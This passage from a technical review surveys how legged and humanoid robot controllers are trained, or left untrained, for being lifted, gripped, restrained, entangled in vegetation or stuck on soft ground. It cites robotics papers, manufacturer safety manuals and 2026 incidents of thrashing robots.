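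Training a policy to walk does not reward it for turning the robot's body in the air. Olsen and colleagues trained a policy only for this task, starting each simulated robot in almost any orientation and with its legs in almost any position. They then hung the real robot from a rope with a swivel and commanded it to roll and to turn left or right. It reached the commanded angles, but it also oscillated about other axes because it could swing on the rope.

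They found another gap in training when they mounted the robot on a rod. The simulator had no gravity, so the hip motors never had to hold the legs up during training. The researchers think this may have worsened the robot's pitch control. Hanging a robot from a hoist can therefore also create conditions missing from a flight policy's training, because the robot has to hold its legs up against gravity, whereas in a jump the legs fall with the body.

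HAFO rewards still legs, which suits a robot near workers or a window, while Olympus rewards large leg movements, which suit a robot about to land. A developer who adds suspension to training has to choose which behaviour to reward, because the physics does not determine which is right.

### Carrying a powered robot

Manufacturers mostly handle carrying by forbidding it while the robot is on. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* instructs users to power the robot off before handling, moving or lifting it, because it "may flail its legs in an attempt to control its balance." The mechanism is the same as on a hoist, but the person's hands and face are near the legs. If a 40 cm leg swings at 10 radians per second, the foot moves at 4 m/s.

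Since only part of Spot's controller is learned, flailing may also affect conventional controllers that expect the feet to reach the ground.

Other companies give similar instructions:

- Under Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021), owners must not lift the robot after switching to sport mode, because it may move unpredictably and injure someone.
- The rule in Unitree's *Go2 User Manual* (2023) is stricter, and forbids lifting the robot at any time after it has powered up.
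- UBTECH prohibits people from carrying its Walker Tienkung humanoid while it is on, and requires a special transfer device for moving it.

These warnings show that manufacturers expect trouble when someone lifts a running robot, but not how often it happens or how hard the legs hit. There appear to be few published experiments on carrying a running robot, though there is more research on human contact in general. Dong and colleagues' lift onto a platform is related, but the robot hangs upright from a rope, away from people. Someone who carries a robot dog under one arm may tilt it by 90 degrees, trap two of its legs and shake it with every step. HAFO penalizes tilt even when the rope pulls, so it does little to train the robot to tolerate being held sideways.

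Turning the robot off has its own hazards. Spot's carrying handles are at the hip joints, and Boston Dynamics warns that loose legs can pinch fingers there even without power. A standing robot also has to be lowered in a controlled way. The H1's emergency stop switches the motors to damping, which lowers the robot slowly to the ground.

Some start-up routines nevertheless require a person to hold a powered robot. According to MYBOTSHOP's *R1 User Manual*, Unitree's R1 humanoid cannot balance while getting up, so an operator has to support it by a handle behind the shoulders until its control mode is running. The H1 has a similar routine for starting from a chair, in which the operator holds a bracket on its back, turns on walking mode and gradually lets go. In both cases the balance controller starts while someone is still touching the robot, but the feet are on the floor and the trunk is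 nearly upright, so the support resembles a steady push more than a lift.

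## Why is it hard to simulate people holding or restraining a robot?

An operator who steadies a rising R1 by its handle applies a nearly constant push. The forces are much harder to simulate when someone grabs a walking robot to stop it, or wraps both arms around one to carry it away. Developers can apply a force to any part of a simulated robot, as Dong and colleagues did with the rope in HAFO, but they need a formula for that force, and the force from people's hands doesn't follow a simple one. Developers can also add a simulated person, but this takes more computing and still leaves out much of how a grip works.

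### People react to the robot

A rope's pull depends on the robot's position and velocity, but a person's pull also depends on what the robot did a moment ago. Someone holding a struggling robot may tighten their grip, move a slipping hand, or let go because a leg came too close. A simulator can sample friction or mass before an episode starts because the policy's actions don't change them. A person's force is partly a response to those actions, so it can't be sampled in advance.

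Suppose a 35 kg humanoid has a command to walk backwards, and a person facing it grips both of its upper arms. The simplest model treats each hand as a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 1,000 N/m. When the robot has moved a distance $x$ away, the hands pull it back with a total force of:

$$F = 2kx$$

The pull is 100 N at 5 cm and 200 N at 10 cm. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the robot's feet slip at 206 N, so it can move about 10 cm away before it slides. A policy can learn to handle this because the same distance always produces the same pull.

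Now suppose the person tightens their grip when the robot struggles. About 0.2 seconds after feeling a total force $F_n$, they stiffen each arm to:

$$k_{n+1} = k_0\left(1 + \frac{F_n}{200\ \text{N}}\right)$$

$k_0$ is the original stiffness of 1,000 N/m. The table shows the total pull if the robot stays at the same distance while the person adjusts.

| Distance | Two plain springs | After one adjustment | After two | Final pull |
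|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 50 N | 63 N | 66 N | 67 N |
| 5 cm | 100 N | 150 N | 175 N | 200 N |
| 7.5 cm | 150 N | 263 N | 347 N | 600 N |
| 10 cm | 200 N | 400 N | 600 N | keeps growing |

The robot's feet slip above 206 N, so it can now stay only about 5 cm away, half as far as with the plain springs. The extra force also arrives late, after a policy running at 50 Hz has sent ten commands, so the movement that caused the stronger pull may already be over.

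The person might also let go. If the robot is leaning back against a 200 N pull when this happens, its feet keep pushing it backwards with about 200 N until the policy adjusts. After 0.1 seconds it is moving backwards at about 0.6 m/s, roughly as if it had received one ordinary training push. A policy may therefore cope better with the release than with the hold.

The tightening formula is only an illustration. Some people would loosen their grip instead, and the 200 N is a guess. A realistic version would require measuring how people respond.

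### Hands, sleeves and skin

A hand holds on through friction. If someone squeezes a robot's forearm with 80 N between thumb and fingers, and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each side of the grip can resist 40 N along the arm, for a total of 80 N before it slides. On smooth plastic or a loose cloth cover with a coefficient of 0.2, the same squeeze holds only 32 N. A simulated spring never slides, and if it is attached at one point, it can't stop the forearm from twisting the way a closed hand can.

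*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a Unitree G1 to give way when people touch its arms, using springs to represent the people. The paper lists friction and the softness of human tissue among the effects that the springs leave out. The spring forces also act in only one direction, dropping to zero when the robot's arm moves away from the contact. This matches a palm pressing on the arm but not a hand closed around it, which resists movement both ways.

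Simulated people usually have hard bodies built from simple shapes. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026) used capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*. Two hard shapes touch at a few points, which can jump from one time step to the next. Real flesh gives way and spreads the load. Lu and colleagues describe the contact forces that physics engines produce as noisy, local and uncoordinated, which is one reason they chose springs.

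### Contact anywhere on the body

A person can hold a robot by the wrist, neck, waist or ankle, or by several of these at once. Applying a force computed from a formula at any of these points takes almost no extra computing. It is harder to choose combinations of forces that a real person would produce. A person's two hands belong to one body, so they don't pull in unrelated directions, and lifting the robot's arm by the wrist also moves its elbow.

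Lu and colleagues take the anchor points of their springs from whole postures in recordings of human movement, so the pulls on the shoulder, elbow and hand lead towards a pose that an arm can reach. But the recordings also limit the forces. Shoulders move little in them, so the training forces on the shoulders are small, even though shoulders are an obvious place to grab a humanoid.

Simulating the contact itself takes more computation. A humanoid with 30 rigid parts and a person with 16 have 480 pairs of parts that could touch. The simulator can quickly rule out pairs that are far apart, but in a hug or a struggle many are close together. Developers of walking controllers often save time by simulating contact only at the feet and hands. *Embrace Collisions* (2025), by Zhuang and Zhao, by contrast, trains humanoid movements in which other parts of the body touch the ground. But the ground,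 unlike a person, doesn't move or grip the robot's limbs.

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained AIREC, a humanoid on a mobile base, to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. They modeled the person as spheres and cylinders connected by 15 joints and ran 2,048 copies of the simulation on one graphics card. Learning to move a large ball took about 30 minutes, and learning to move the person took about 60. They attribute most of the extra time to simulating a jointed body in contact with other things.

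An hour of computing is still practical, so computing time alone doesn't explain why training omits people. Simulation takes more computation if the robot also needs to see the person. Shibata and colleagues rendered a realistic human body for the robot's depth camera and trained with 128 parallel copies, compared with the 4,096 that Rudin and colleagues used for walking.

### Little data on how people grab robots

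Developers can weigh a robot's trunk or time its motors, but they have no comparable standard way to measure how people grab a robot. Recordings of people touching one another are a weak substitute. Motion capture records positions but not forces, and the recordings that Shibata and colleagues used don't note who touches whom, or when, so the team had to infer the contacts. Their software looked for moments when one person's arm came within 15 cm of the other person's body. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then checked each candidate in a rendered video.

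The researchers compared the inferred contacts with 80 clips they had labelled by hand. For hugs, only about 8% of the inferred contacts were correct, and the method found about 20% of the real ones. For handshakes, the figures were 44% and 66%. The test is strict because contact points must match to within 10 cm, but the results show that positions alone are a poor guide to contact in a close hold. A third of the labelled contacts in hugs involved the torso or pelvis of the person initiating the contact, but the software searched only the arms and hands.

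The group filtered out some of the most relevant examples. It removed 255 of 1,355 clips because the movement did not match its label, including clips of people lifting each other, which would be infeasible or unsafe for a G1. The camera-based policy also trained only on clips in which the partner stays in view, because the robot's camera can't see behind it. These choices are sensible for teaching hugs and handshakes, but they exclude clips in which someone seizes the robot from behind.

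Published force limits mostly cover how hard a robot may press on a person, rather than how hard a person may hold a robot. Lu and colleagues limited the force of their robot's arms to between 5 and 15 N. Over a contact of 0.25 cm², 15 N is 60 N/cm², which is below the pain thresholds they cite from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Those thresholds are 120 N/cm² for the chest and 160 N/cm² for the back and shoulders. They also cite one measurement of how hard people squeeze, from a study of children's hugs. Strong hugs reached about 18 kPa, or 29 N over a 16 cm² contact. An adult trying to stop a falling robot would presumably use much more force.

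### The risk of testing with people

A developer could collect better data by asking volunteers to restrain a running robot, but the volunteers would be within reach of its legs. Researchers therefore start with instruments and dummies. Lu and colleagues pulled the robot's wrist with a handheld force gauge and had the robot hug a mannequin covered with pressure sensors. They deliberately misaligned the mannequin in some trials. The robot also hugged people, but with a force limit. It sometimes exceeded that limit by 1 to 3 N, which is harmless in a gentle hug.

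Miller and colleagues used a medical mannequin 155 cm tall that weighs 15 kg, much less than a person of that height. The robot replayed movements recorded in simulation, and the policy could not adjust them to what was happening, so the trials did not test its reactions. The robot completed the transfer from bed to wheelchair, but some attempts failed even with the same movements. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place and could not tip over, so Miller and colleagues had to eliminate large contact forces that would have overturned the real one.

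Mannequins are safe to use because they can't get hurt, but they are poor models of a person restraining a robot because they don't pull away or tighten their grip. Miller and colleagues name motor strength and safety as the remaining barriers to trials with people, and call safety the more fundamental one. There is no guarantee that a neural network will keep the robot's movements safe when what the robot senses changes slightly.

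### Training with forces on the hands

One of the older substitutes for a simulated person is a leash. In 2023, DeFazio and colleagues trained a robot guide dog to handle tugs from the person it leads. The force comes from a real person, but it acts on the robot at one known place while all four feet can still push against the ground.

*FALCON* applies random forces to both hands of a humanoid. The developers wanted strong forces, but a force that the arm can't resist teaches it little. They therefore calculate how much each joint can take before they apply anything. In simplified form, the largest force in one direction is:

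$$f_{\max} = \min_{j}\ \frac{\tau^{\text{limit}}_j - \tau^{\text{gravity}}_j}{|J_j|}$$

For each joint $j$, $\tau^{\text{limit}}_j$ is the most torque its motor can produce, $\tau^{\text{gravity}}_j$ is the torque it uses to hold up the arm, and $J_j$ is the lever arm of the force. The joint that reaches its torque limit first determines how much force the arm can resist. Suppose a shoulder can produce 25 Nm, uses 5 Nm to hold up the arm, and has a lever arm of 0.4 m. It can resist 50 N at the hand. With the hand drawn in to 0.2 m, the shoulder could resist 100 N, but a wrist with 4.5 Nm to spare and a lever arm of 0.08 m would then limit the force to 56 N.

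The training draws forces within these limits, divides them among three directions, and increases them as the robot improves. When the developers instead drew forces from a fixed range of up to 100 N and ignored the joint limits, training stalled at 60% of full strength. The final error in the arm joints under the largest forces was 0.61, compared with 0.36 when the forces stayed within the limits. On real robots, the controller pulled a cart with up to 100 N and opened doors with up to 40 N.

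A person's grip differs from these forces in several ways. The forces act only on the hands and include no twisting, limitations the developers acknowledge. Because of the torque calculation, the robot never meets a force its arms can't resist, but an adult who grabs its wrist can easily exert one. While the robot walks, horizontal forces always point against its direction of travel, as a cart's do, so they never pull it forwards. As in *HAFO*, the randomization table omits these forces.

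*FALCON* also rewards the robot for keeping its arms where they should be despite the force, and Li and colleagues' *Thor* (2025) aims for strong reactions in forceful tasks. This is useful when the robot is pulling a cart, but a person who takes hold of its arm may want the arm to move.

### Training the robot to give way

A robot can learn to resist people even when nobody intends it to. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoftMimic* that developers often push the robot at random during training while still rewarding it for following the original movement. The policy then earns the most reward by being as stiff as possible. The stiff policy they used for comparison behaved like a spring of about 550 N/m at the hand, so moving its hand 10 cm took about 55 N.

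Lu and colleagues measured something similar on a real G1. They compared their controller with two others, one trained without outside forces and one trained with forces of up to 30 N on the hands. Moving the robot's wrist took a peak of 25 N on the force gauge with the first and 51 N with the second. With both, the robot shifted its torso instead of letting the arm move, and it often lost its balance. The order reversed in a simulated test that tried to pull the robot out of a hugging pose. The policy trained without forces pulled back with more than 20 N at the hand, and the one trained with them with about 13 N. Force training therefore doesn't reliably make a robot stiffer or softer, and the result depends a lot on how the reward trains it to respond to the force.

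*SoftMimic* rewards the robot for moving with the force. If an outside force $F$ acts on a hand, the target position becomes:

$$p_{\text{target}} = p_{\text{reference}} + \frac{F}{K}$$

The user chooses the stiffness $K$. At 1,000 N/m, a 20 N pull moves the hand 2 cm. At 40 N/m, it moves the hand 50 cm, if the arm can reach that far. Training covers roughly this range of stiffness, which is limited by what the robot can sense. The robot has no force sensor in its hand and estimates forces from its joints, with an average error of about 4 N. At 40 N/m, that error shifts the hand by 10 cm, the most the researchers would accept.

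A robot that gives way to a force strays from its reference movement, and imitation training often ends the episode when that happens. Margolis and colleagues describe this conflict and avoid it by calculating in advance how the whole body should move under many different forces. The policy receives the original movement but is rewarded for following the adjusted one, so it has to infer the force.

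*SoftMimic* also simulates a more varied outside force than a constant pull, using a spring of random stiffness that draws one part of the robot towards a moving point. A very soft spring acts like a steady force, and a very stiff one acts like an immovable object. Suppose a person whose arm has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m tries to move the robot's hand 20 cm. If the robot's stiffness is 550 N/m, the person pulls with about 71 N and the hand moves 13 cm. If it is 40 N/m, the person pulls with about 8 N and the hand moves 19 cm. The simulated spring covers the plain-spring version of the grip on the upper arms quite well, at least for one arm. It doesn't cover a person who tightens their grip, because the spring's stiffness doesn't change with how hard the robot resists.

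*GentleHumanoid* extends the idea to six points, the shoulders, elbows and hands. In training, the simulator selects a new combination every five seconds:

| Points under force | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| none | 40% |
| one point | 15% |
| one whole arm | 30% |
| both arms | 15% |

The controller also caps the force with which it pulls each point back towards its planned position. If the cap is 10 N, an arm should resist a 5 N pull and move with a 20 N pull. On the real robot, the force needed to move the arm stayed between 5 and 15 N across different postures.

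Training also limits the outside force at each point to 30 N. If the combined force on the robot exceeds 30 N, the simulator adds an opposing force to the torso to cancel the excess. This prevents the springs from knocking the robot over. But 30 N is only 9% of the weight of a 35 kg humanoid, so training never includes the robot being dragged or held in place by its arms.

According to *BRACE* (2026), an earlier controller called FACET applies the spring idea to the whole body by imitating a spring and damper at the robot's centre of mass. This suits a tug on a leash or a hand against the trunk, but it doesn't specify how a gripped arm should move. The controller in *BRACE* switches on command between pushing with a chosen force and keeping to a movement despite a load. A robot that someone grabs has to make a similar choice without a command, and it can't easily tell a heavy box, which it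 should hold up, from a person, to whom it should yield.

### Simulated people

Researchers are now putting simulated people into training, mostly for friendly contact. Shibata and colleagues taught a G1 to hug, shake hands, high-five, link arms and pat someone on the back. The simulated partner follows a recorded human movement. Motors in its joints keep it on that movement, much as a PD controller does for a robot, so the partner pushes back when the robot presses on it. The reward favours contact forces within a comfortable range and penalizes contact at parts of the robot that shouldn't touch anyone.

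On the real G1, 31 of 50 attempts succeeded, including 8 of 10 hugs. The person stood still in the hug trials. The simulated partner is equally predictable, because it keeps following the recording even if the robot struggles. Shibata and colleagues leave to future work the problem of safely breaking off contact when the partner pulls away. A pretrained walking controller moves the legs, and the new policy sends it only four commands, for speed, turning and body height. How the legs respond to a firm hold therefore depends largely on the walking controller's earlier training.

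Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations*, also taught a G1 to hug and shake hands from recordings of two people. In both projects, the robot starts or joins the contact, and it doesn't learn what to do when someone grabs it unexpectedly.

Miller and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the robot holds the person. To imitate spasms and other sudden movements, they applied random forces of 300 to 500 N to the simulated person's chest, with a 10% chance at each time step. The robot learned to wrap its hand over the person's shoulder and hold them closer to its torso, although the reward did not specify a tighter hold.

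Holding on is probably the right response to a spasm, but a person who pushes to get free needs the robot to let go. A policy can't learn the difference from random forces. It could learn it only if the simulated person had a goal and the reward counted letting go as a success.

Other researchers are building simulated people who can move for themselves. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a full-body model with muscles and a skeleton. A learned controller moves the model and adapts its behaviour. The simulation provides muscle forces that would be hard to measure in a real person, and the researchers used it to improve a wearable exoskeleton. In *Beyond Heuristics* (2026), a simulated person walks with the help of a robot that follows behind and steps in when they lose their balance. A spring and damper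 connect the person's pelvis to the robot in three directions of movement and three of rotation.

These models could eventually simulate the person who grips a robot's arms. But a learned controller that makes a simulated person walk naturally may not have learned to restrain anything, and someone still has to set the stiffness and damping of the connection between the two bodies. If those values are badly chosen, the robot will learn to deal with a grip that no person has.

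The table compares the training methods with the earlier example, in which a person holds both upper arms and pulls with 100 N or more.

| Training | What it has in common with the grip | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *FALCON* | forces up to about 100 N on both arms | forces act on the hands, and the robot can always resist them |
| Margolis and colleagues | springs from very soft to nearly rigid | stiffness doesn't depend on the robot's struggling |
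| Lu and colleagues | springs on both arms, including shoulders and elbows | total pull above 30 N, and hands that hold in both directions |
| Shibata and colleagues | a physical body that pushes back | a partner who changes their behaviour in response |
| Miller and colleagues | whole-body contact and sudden forces | the robot holds the person, who never grips it |

A developer could combine several of these rows. For example, the stiffness in *SoftMimic* could rise with the force, as in the tightening formula, and the springs could act on both upper arms. The developer would still have to guess the values, but developers usually handle unknown friction the same way, by training on a wide range of guesses.

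### Two incidents in 2026

In February 2026, news outlets reported on a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. According to Futurism, a man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab the robot to stop it from falling. Its limbs thrashed as it hit the ground, and one hit him in the nose, making it bleed.

Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for Booster Robotics, a rival maker of humanoids, attributed the kick to training. He wrote that Unitree's robots learn "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall" and that the kick came during such an attempt. He may well be right about how such policies work, since fall-recovery training normally involves a robot alone on the floor. If the reward doesn't account for people, a fast leg swing incurs only the ordinary penalties for torque and speed.

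But a policy that had never practised on the floor could look much the same on video, because it would keep sending walking commands. Futurism's report includes no logs or statement from Unitree to settle which explanation is true. It notes that other G1s often, but not always, thrash when they fall. The man's grip may not have affected the robot's movements, because it was already falling when he reached for it.

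The other incident happened at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. NDTV (2026) reports that a humanoid fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote control reportedly stopped working. Several engineers tried to hold it down and seemed unable to switch it off immediately. The report is based on a video that spread on social media, and it does not identify the manufacturer or any cause beyond the lost connection. Adnkronos, an Italian news agency, also describes a robot on the ground that kept moving its legs after its remote control failed, but does not mention anyone holding it.

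According to NDTV, the robot began thrashing before the engineers took hold of it, so the restraint did not start the thrashing, but it could have made the robot push harder. If someone holds a knee 0.5 radians (29 degrees) short of its target and the joint's stiffness is 100 Nm per radian, the motor pushes back with up to 50 Nm of torque. At a foot 30 cm below the knee, that is a force of about 170 N, roughly the weight of 17 kg. The engineers would have had to resist such a force at each limb they tried to hold.

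## What happens when legs are caught or the body is propped up?

On outdoor walks, a vine can hold a robot's leg back much as a person's hand does, and a log under the belly can carry its weight much as a hoist does. To study these situations, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026), in *ForEnt*, walked a Unitree Go2 through eight sites in the Southampton Common Woodlands in England and published the sensor recordings. They call a robot *entrapped* when it cannot keep moving forward without outside help.

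### Sixty-nine entrapments in 1.7 km

The Go2 trotted at two strides per second and up to 1 m/s, using a learned gait from Unitree's public training code, while an operator steered. When the robot got stuck, the operator held the forward command for about three seconds before trying to steer it free. If it was still stuck after 10 to 15 seconds, or if it fell, the operator moved it by hand to flat ground.

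To find the events, a program marked every period longer than three seconds in which the commanded and actual forward speeds differed by more than 0.3 m/s. A person then checked each period against video and sensor logs, discarded false alarms such as turns, and labelled the rest. The count leaves out snags that the robot escaped within three seconds, or about six strides.

| Type | What happens | Events |
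|---|---|---|
| Trip | a swinging leg hits something rigid, typically the edge of a fallen log | 33 |
| Entanglement | vegetation holds a swinging leg, most often at the knee | 21 |
| Suspension | the trunk rests on a log or thick branch, and the feet lose grip | 10 |
| Soft soil | the feet sink into loose or waterlogged ground and drag | 5 |

Each event also has a severity level:

- **Level 1:** the operator frees the robot by remote control.
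- **Level 2:** the robot falls or stays stuck, and the operator lifts it back onto the path.
- **Level 3:** the motors shut down to protect themselves, or a sensor mount breaks, and the walk ends.

A level 2 rescue can expose the policy to a second condition it wasn't trained on. Unless the operator stops the controller first, the policy will still be running when the robot goes from being stuck to being carried.

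The robot averaged one entrapment every 25 m, but Kirdwichai and Tarapore designed the dataset to concentrate failures, so this is not a general failure rate. The robot walked 227 m at one site without an entrapment and got entangled twice within 12 m at another. Kirdwichai and Tarapore also expect a small robot like the Go2 to get stuck more easily than a Spot or an ANYmal. But robots in other forest projects have had similar trouble. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes one that sank to its body in a bog and one that fell in dense undergrowth, and names such undergrowth as the main target for future work.

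Cameras may not give enough warning. Kirdwichai and Tarapore trained a method on the first half of each walk to learn from images which ground a robot can cross, then tested it on the second half. On one walk that included waterlogged ground, which looked like firm soil, its accuracy was between 11% and 20%, depending on the image-processing method.

### What ordinary training covers

Trips were the most common failure, although they are the closest to ordinary training, which often includes rigid bumps and steps. The policy was blind, so it could detect a log only by hitting it. The logs may also have been higher than any step it had trained on, but the paper does not list the gait's training ranges.

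Entanglement differs more from the training conditions. At 1 m/s and two strides per second, each foot has to travel 0.5 m forward while it is in the air. If a vine stops the foot after 10 cm, it lands 40 cm short of its intended foothold while the trunk keeps moving. Rigid simulated terrain has nothing that can hold a leg like this.

Suspension, by contrast, can occur in a simulator with rigid terrain, because the trunk can come to rest on a simulated step as easily as on a real log. But many set-ups end the episode as soon as the trunk touches anything, so the policy never practises getting off.

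A simple force balance shows why the robot gets stuck. Suppose the log carries a force $N$ of the robot's weight $mg$. The feet can push forward with at most $\mu_{\text{feet}}(mg-N)$, while friction on the belly resists with up to $\mu_{\text{log}}N$. The feet can drag the trunk off only if:

$$N < mg\,\frac{\mu_{\text{feet}}}{\mu_{\text{feet}}+\mu_{\text{log}}}$$

If the friction coefficient is 0.6 at both the feet and the log, the robot gets stuck once the log carries more than half of the robot's weight. If the feet are instead on wet leaves with a coefficient of 0.3, it gets stuck once the log carries more than a third. The robot might still escape by pressing its feet down to raise its body, or by shifting its weight.

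### Sensing a caught leg from its motors

A robot can detect a vine without vision or touch sensors by noticing that a leg moves less than it should given its motor torques. Yim, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Proprioception and reaction for walking among entanglements*, did this with a *momentum-based observer* on a Spirit 40, a commercial four-legged robot. Their controller is conventional, not learned.

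The observer tracks each leg's momentum, $p = M(q)\dot{q}$, where $M$ is the leg's inertia and $\dot{q}$ its joint speeds. It also keeps a prediction $\hat{p}$ of the momentum the leg should have, given the motor torques, gravity and joint friction. The scaled difference, $r = K(p-\hat{p})$, feeds back into the prediction. Putting this into the leg's equation of motion gives:

$$\dot{r} = K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

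Here $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the torque that outside objects apply to the joints. The estimate $r$ therefore follows the true outside torque with a delay of about $1/K$. With the paper's gain of 25 per second, $r$ reaches 63% of a sudden change in 40 milliseconds. The method needs no force sensors or acceleration measurements.

When $r$ exceeds 2 Nm at the hip or knee, the controller treats the leg as stuck. An elastic cord pressing on the shin 20 cm below the knee reaches this threshold with 10 N of force. The cords in the main experiment had a stiffness of about 250 N/m, so the leg would stretch one by about 4 cm before the controller reacted.

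The large forces on a standing leg can hide such a small signal. If $r$ is 15 Nm when the foot leaves the ground, it takes about 80 milliseconds to fall below 2 Nm, which is nearly a third of the time the foot is in the air. Yim and colleagues therefore reset the prediction at the start of each swing.

Once the controller detects a snag, it pulls the leg up quickly while pressing it lightly forward, so that the cord slides down the shin and off the foot. The leg then moves forward at full height before coming down. If the controller detects the snag too late in a step, it starts the next step by retracting the leg.

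The robot got through 14 of 16 laboratory trials. It succeeded in all three attempts with each of four obstacle types (soft cords, a rope, a rigid beam and a mixture) and in two of four attempts with a soccer net. The standard gait got stuck on the first cord in all three attempts. Retracting the legs at every step also worked, but used about 170 W on open ground instead of 87 W. In a preliminary outdoor test in vines 8 cm deep, the robot advanced 1.65 m before falling, compared with 0.33 m for the standard controller. The researchers attribute the fall to errors in the camera-based estimate of the body's position.

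### Why the detector did worse in the forest

The observer relies on several assumptions:

- The robot walks forward at a steady speed with its trunk level.
- The trunk is so much heavier than the legs that the calculation can ignore its acceleration and rotation.
- Obstacles push on the front of a leg and never pull on its surface.
- The controller knows when each foot should be in the air.

Uneven ground breaks the first two assumptions. Suppose a leg weighs 2 kg and its centre of mass is 15 cm below the hip. If the trunk accelerates at 5 m/s², the observer's estimate of hip torque is off by about 1.5 Nm. Ignoring a 20-degree tilt adds an error of about 1 Nm. Together these errors exceed the 2 Nm threshold, so they could cause a false alarm or hide a real vine. A learned gait also breaks the last assumption, because its steps don't follow a fixed timetable.

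Kirdwichai and Tarapore adapted the observer to the Go2 by using foot-force readings to tell when each foot was down. It detected entanglements on stretches where the robot moved steadily, but its true positive rate over the whole dataset was only 16.81%. They attribute the low rate to the observer's assumptions. Their tuning may also have contributed, because they lowered the gain from 25 to 5 to make the observer less sensitive to forces on standing legs. If the units are the same, this increases the time a steady 3 Nm torque takes to trigger the alarm from 44 to 220 milliseconds, which is almost the whole time a foot spends in the air at two strides per second.

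The 16.81% also can't be a share of the 21 entanglements, since three of 21 is 14% and four is 19%. It is probably a share of smaller units, such as time steps. An observer that briefly detected a vine during a ten-second entrapment could score badly on that measure and still be useful for triggering a reaction.

Newer methods replace the fixed equations with learned estimates. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) trains a network to estimate the external force and the body's velocity from the last ten readings, which span 0.18 seconds. The readings include recent commands, which help the network distinguish a deliberate manoeuvre from a load.

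### Why vines are hard to simulate

Plants vary in ways that a camera can't see. In *When Obstacles Bend*, Khizar, Montagnon and colleagues (2026) model a stem as a thin elastic rod and measure its resistance to bending by pushing a robot into it. At distance $s$ from the root, that resistance is:

$$EI(s) = \frac{\pi E d_0^4}{64}\left(1-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{4p}$$

$E$ is the stiffness of the plant material, $d_0$ is the stem's diameter at the root, $L$ is its length and $p$ is how sharply it tapers. A stem twice as thick is 16 times as hard to bend. With $p=1$, the stem is a sixteenth as hard to bend at its middle as at its root.

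Even this model applies only to a stem that bends in one plane, touches the robot at one point and has a free tip. A vine that loops around a leg and has roots at both ends meets none of these conditions. The more general finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces, needs preparation for each shape. According to earlier work that Khizar and colleagues cite, researchers have tested it mainly on simple materials such as foam and cloth.

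A vine can be simulated with less computation as a chain of short segments, but light segments with stiff connections need very short time steps. With 5-gram segments whose connections stretch by 1 mm under 100 N, a simple solver becomes unstable if its steps are longer than about 0.22 milliseconds. That is a ninth of the 2-millisecond step that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used for the Go1. Other solvers can take longer steps, but they need more computation per step or let the vine stretch too much. The simulator also has to check every segment for contact with every part of the leg.

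Simulating a single rope is still practical. *Cooperative Long Rope Skipping via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains humanoids with a rope made of separate pieces and randomizes its length and density. The robots learn to turn the rope and jump over it, but not to free a leg from it.

### Training on soft ground

Researchers have studied soft ground much more than vines. The most detailed methods simulate individual grains, and one second of motion can take days to compute, according to *MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At one day per second, the 820 hours of walking in Rudin and colleagues' training run would take about 8,000 years to simulate. Developers therefore use formulas to calculate the force on the foot.

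The simplest approach is a spring under each tile, as in Kim and Lee's simulated terrain, where tiles sank by 2 to 5 cm. A policy trained with the stiffness changing every 2 m walked as if all the ground were the softest kind, while one trained with changes every 8 m adjusted its steps to the ground it was on.

Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, use *resistive force theory*, which adds up the force on each small patch of the foot:

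$$F = \int_S \alpha\,|z|\,dS$$

Here $|z|$ is the patch's depth below the surface, and $\alpha$ depends on the material and the patch's angle and direction of movement. For a flat foot of area $A$ pressing straight down, this becomes $F = \alpha A|z|$. A 35 kg humanoid standing on one 170 cm² foot sinks about 4 cm if $\alpha$ is 0.5 N/cm³, and about 8 cm in sand half as resistant. Their policy estimates the ground's stiffness from recent joint and body readings, then adjusts how high the robot lifts its feet and how often it steps. They report walking, running and jumping on real sand and basalt.

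Luo and colleagues argue that resistive force theory suits only slow movements, because a fast foot also has to accelerate the grains packed beneath it. Their model adds this effect and divides the sole into 154 elements, so the heel can sink further than the toes. Kamohara and colleagues report running and jumping, which suggests that the simpler theory can still be good enough for training.

These formulas need far less computing than simulating grains. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) found that a soft-soil model took about as long to run as ordinary rigid contact. However, the model sometimes produced erratic forces that made the robot fly or slide. All three models describe loose grains, but the soft ground in *ForEnt* included waterlogged soil, which can hold a foot by suction.

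### Training with traps and obstacles

Few published controllers are trained with simulated snags, and those that are mostly use rigid objects. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) trains a four-legged robot to cross thin bars, small pits and upright poles that its camera usually misses. These obstacles are more like the ones that caused trips in the forest than like the vines.

In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a Unitree G1 to get up when something lies on top of it. Half of the simulated robots train on open ground and half start on the floor beneath a plate, and attempts are not ended early when the robot fails to stand. Two earlier get-up policies, which had never trained under obstacles, succeeded in about 98% of simulated trials on open ground. Under a plate that could only move up and down, they succeeded in 60% and 34% of trials, while the new policy succeeded in 88.5%.

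Training under the plate was not enough by itself. Without the reward for making space between the robot and the plate, success fell to 18.9%, lower than for either policy that had never trained under a plate. The training methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but adding a condition to training can clearly fail without a suitable reward.

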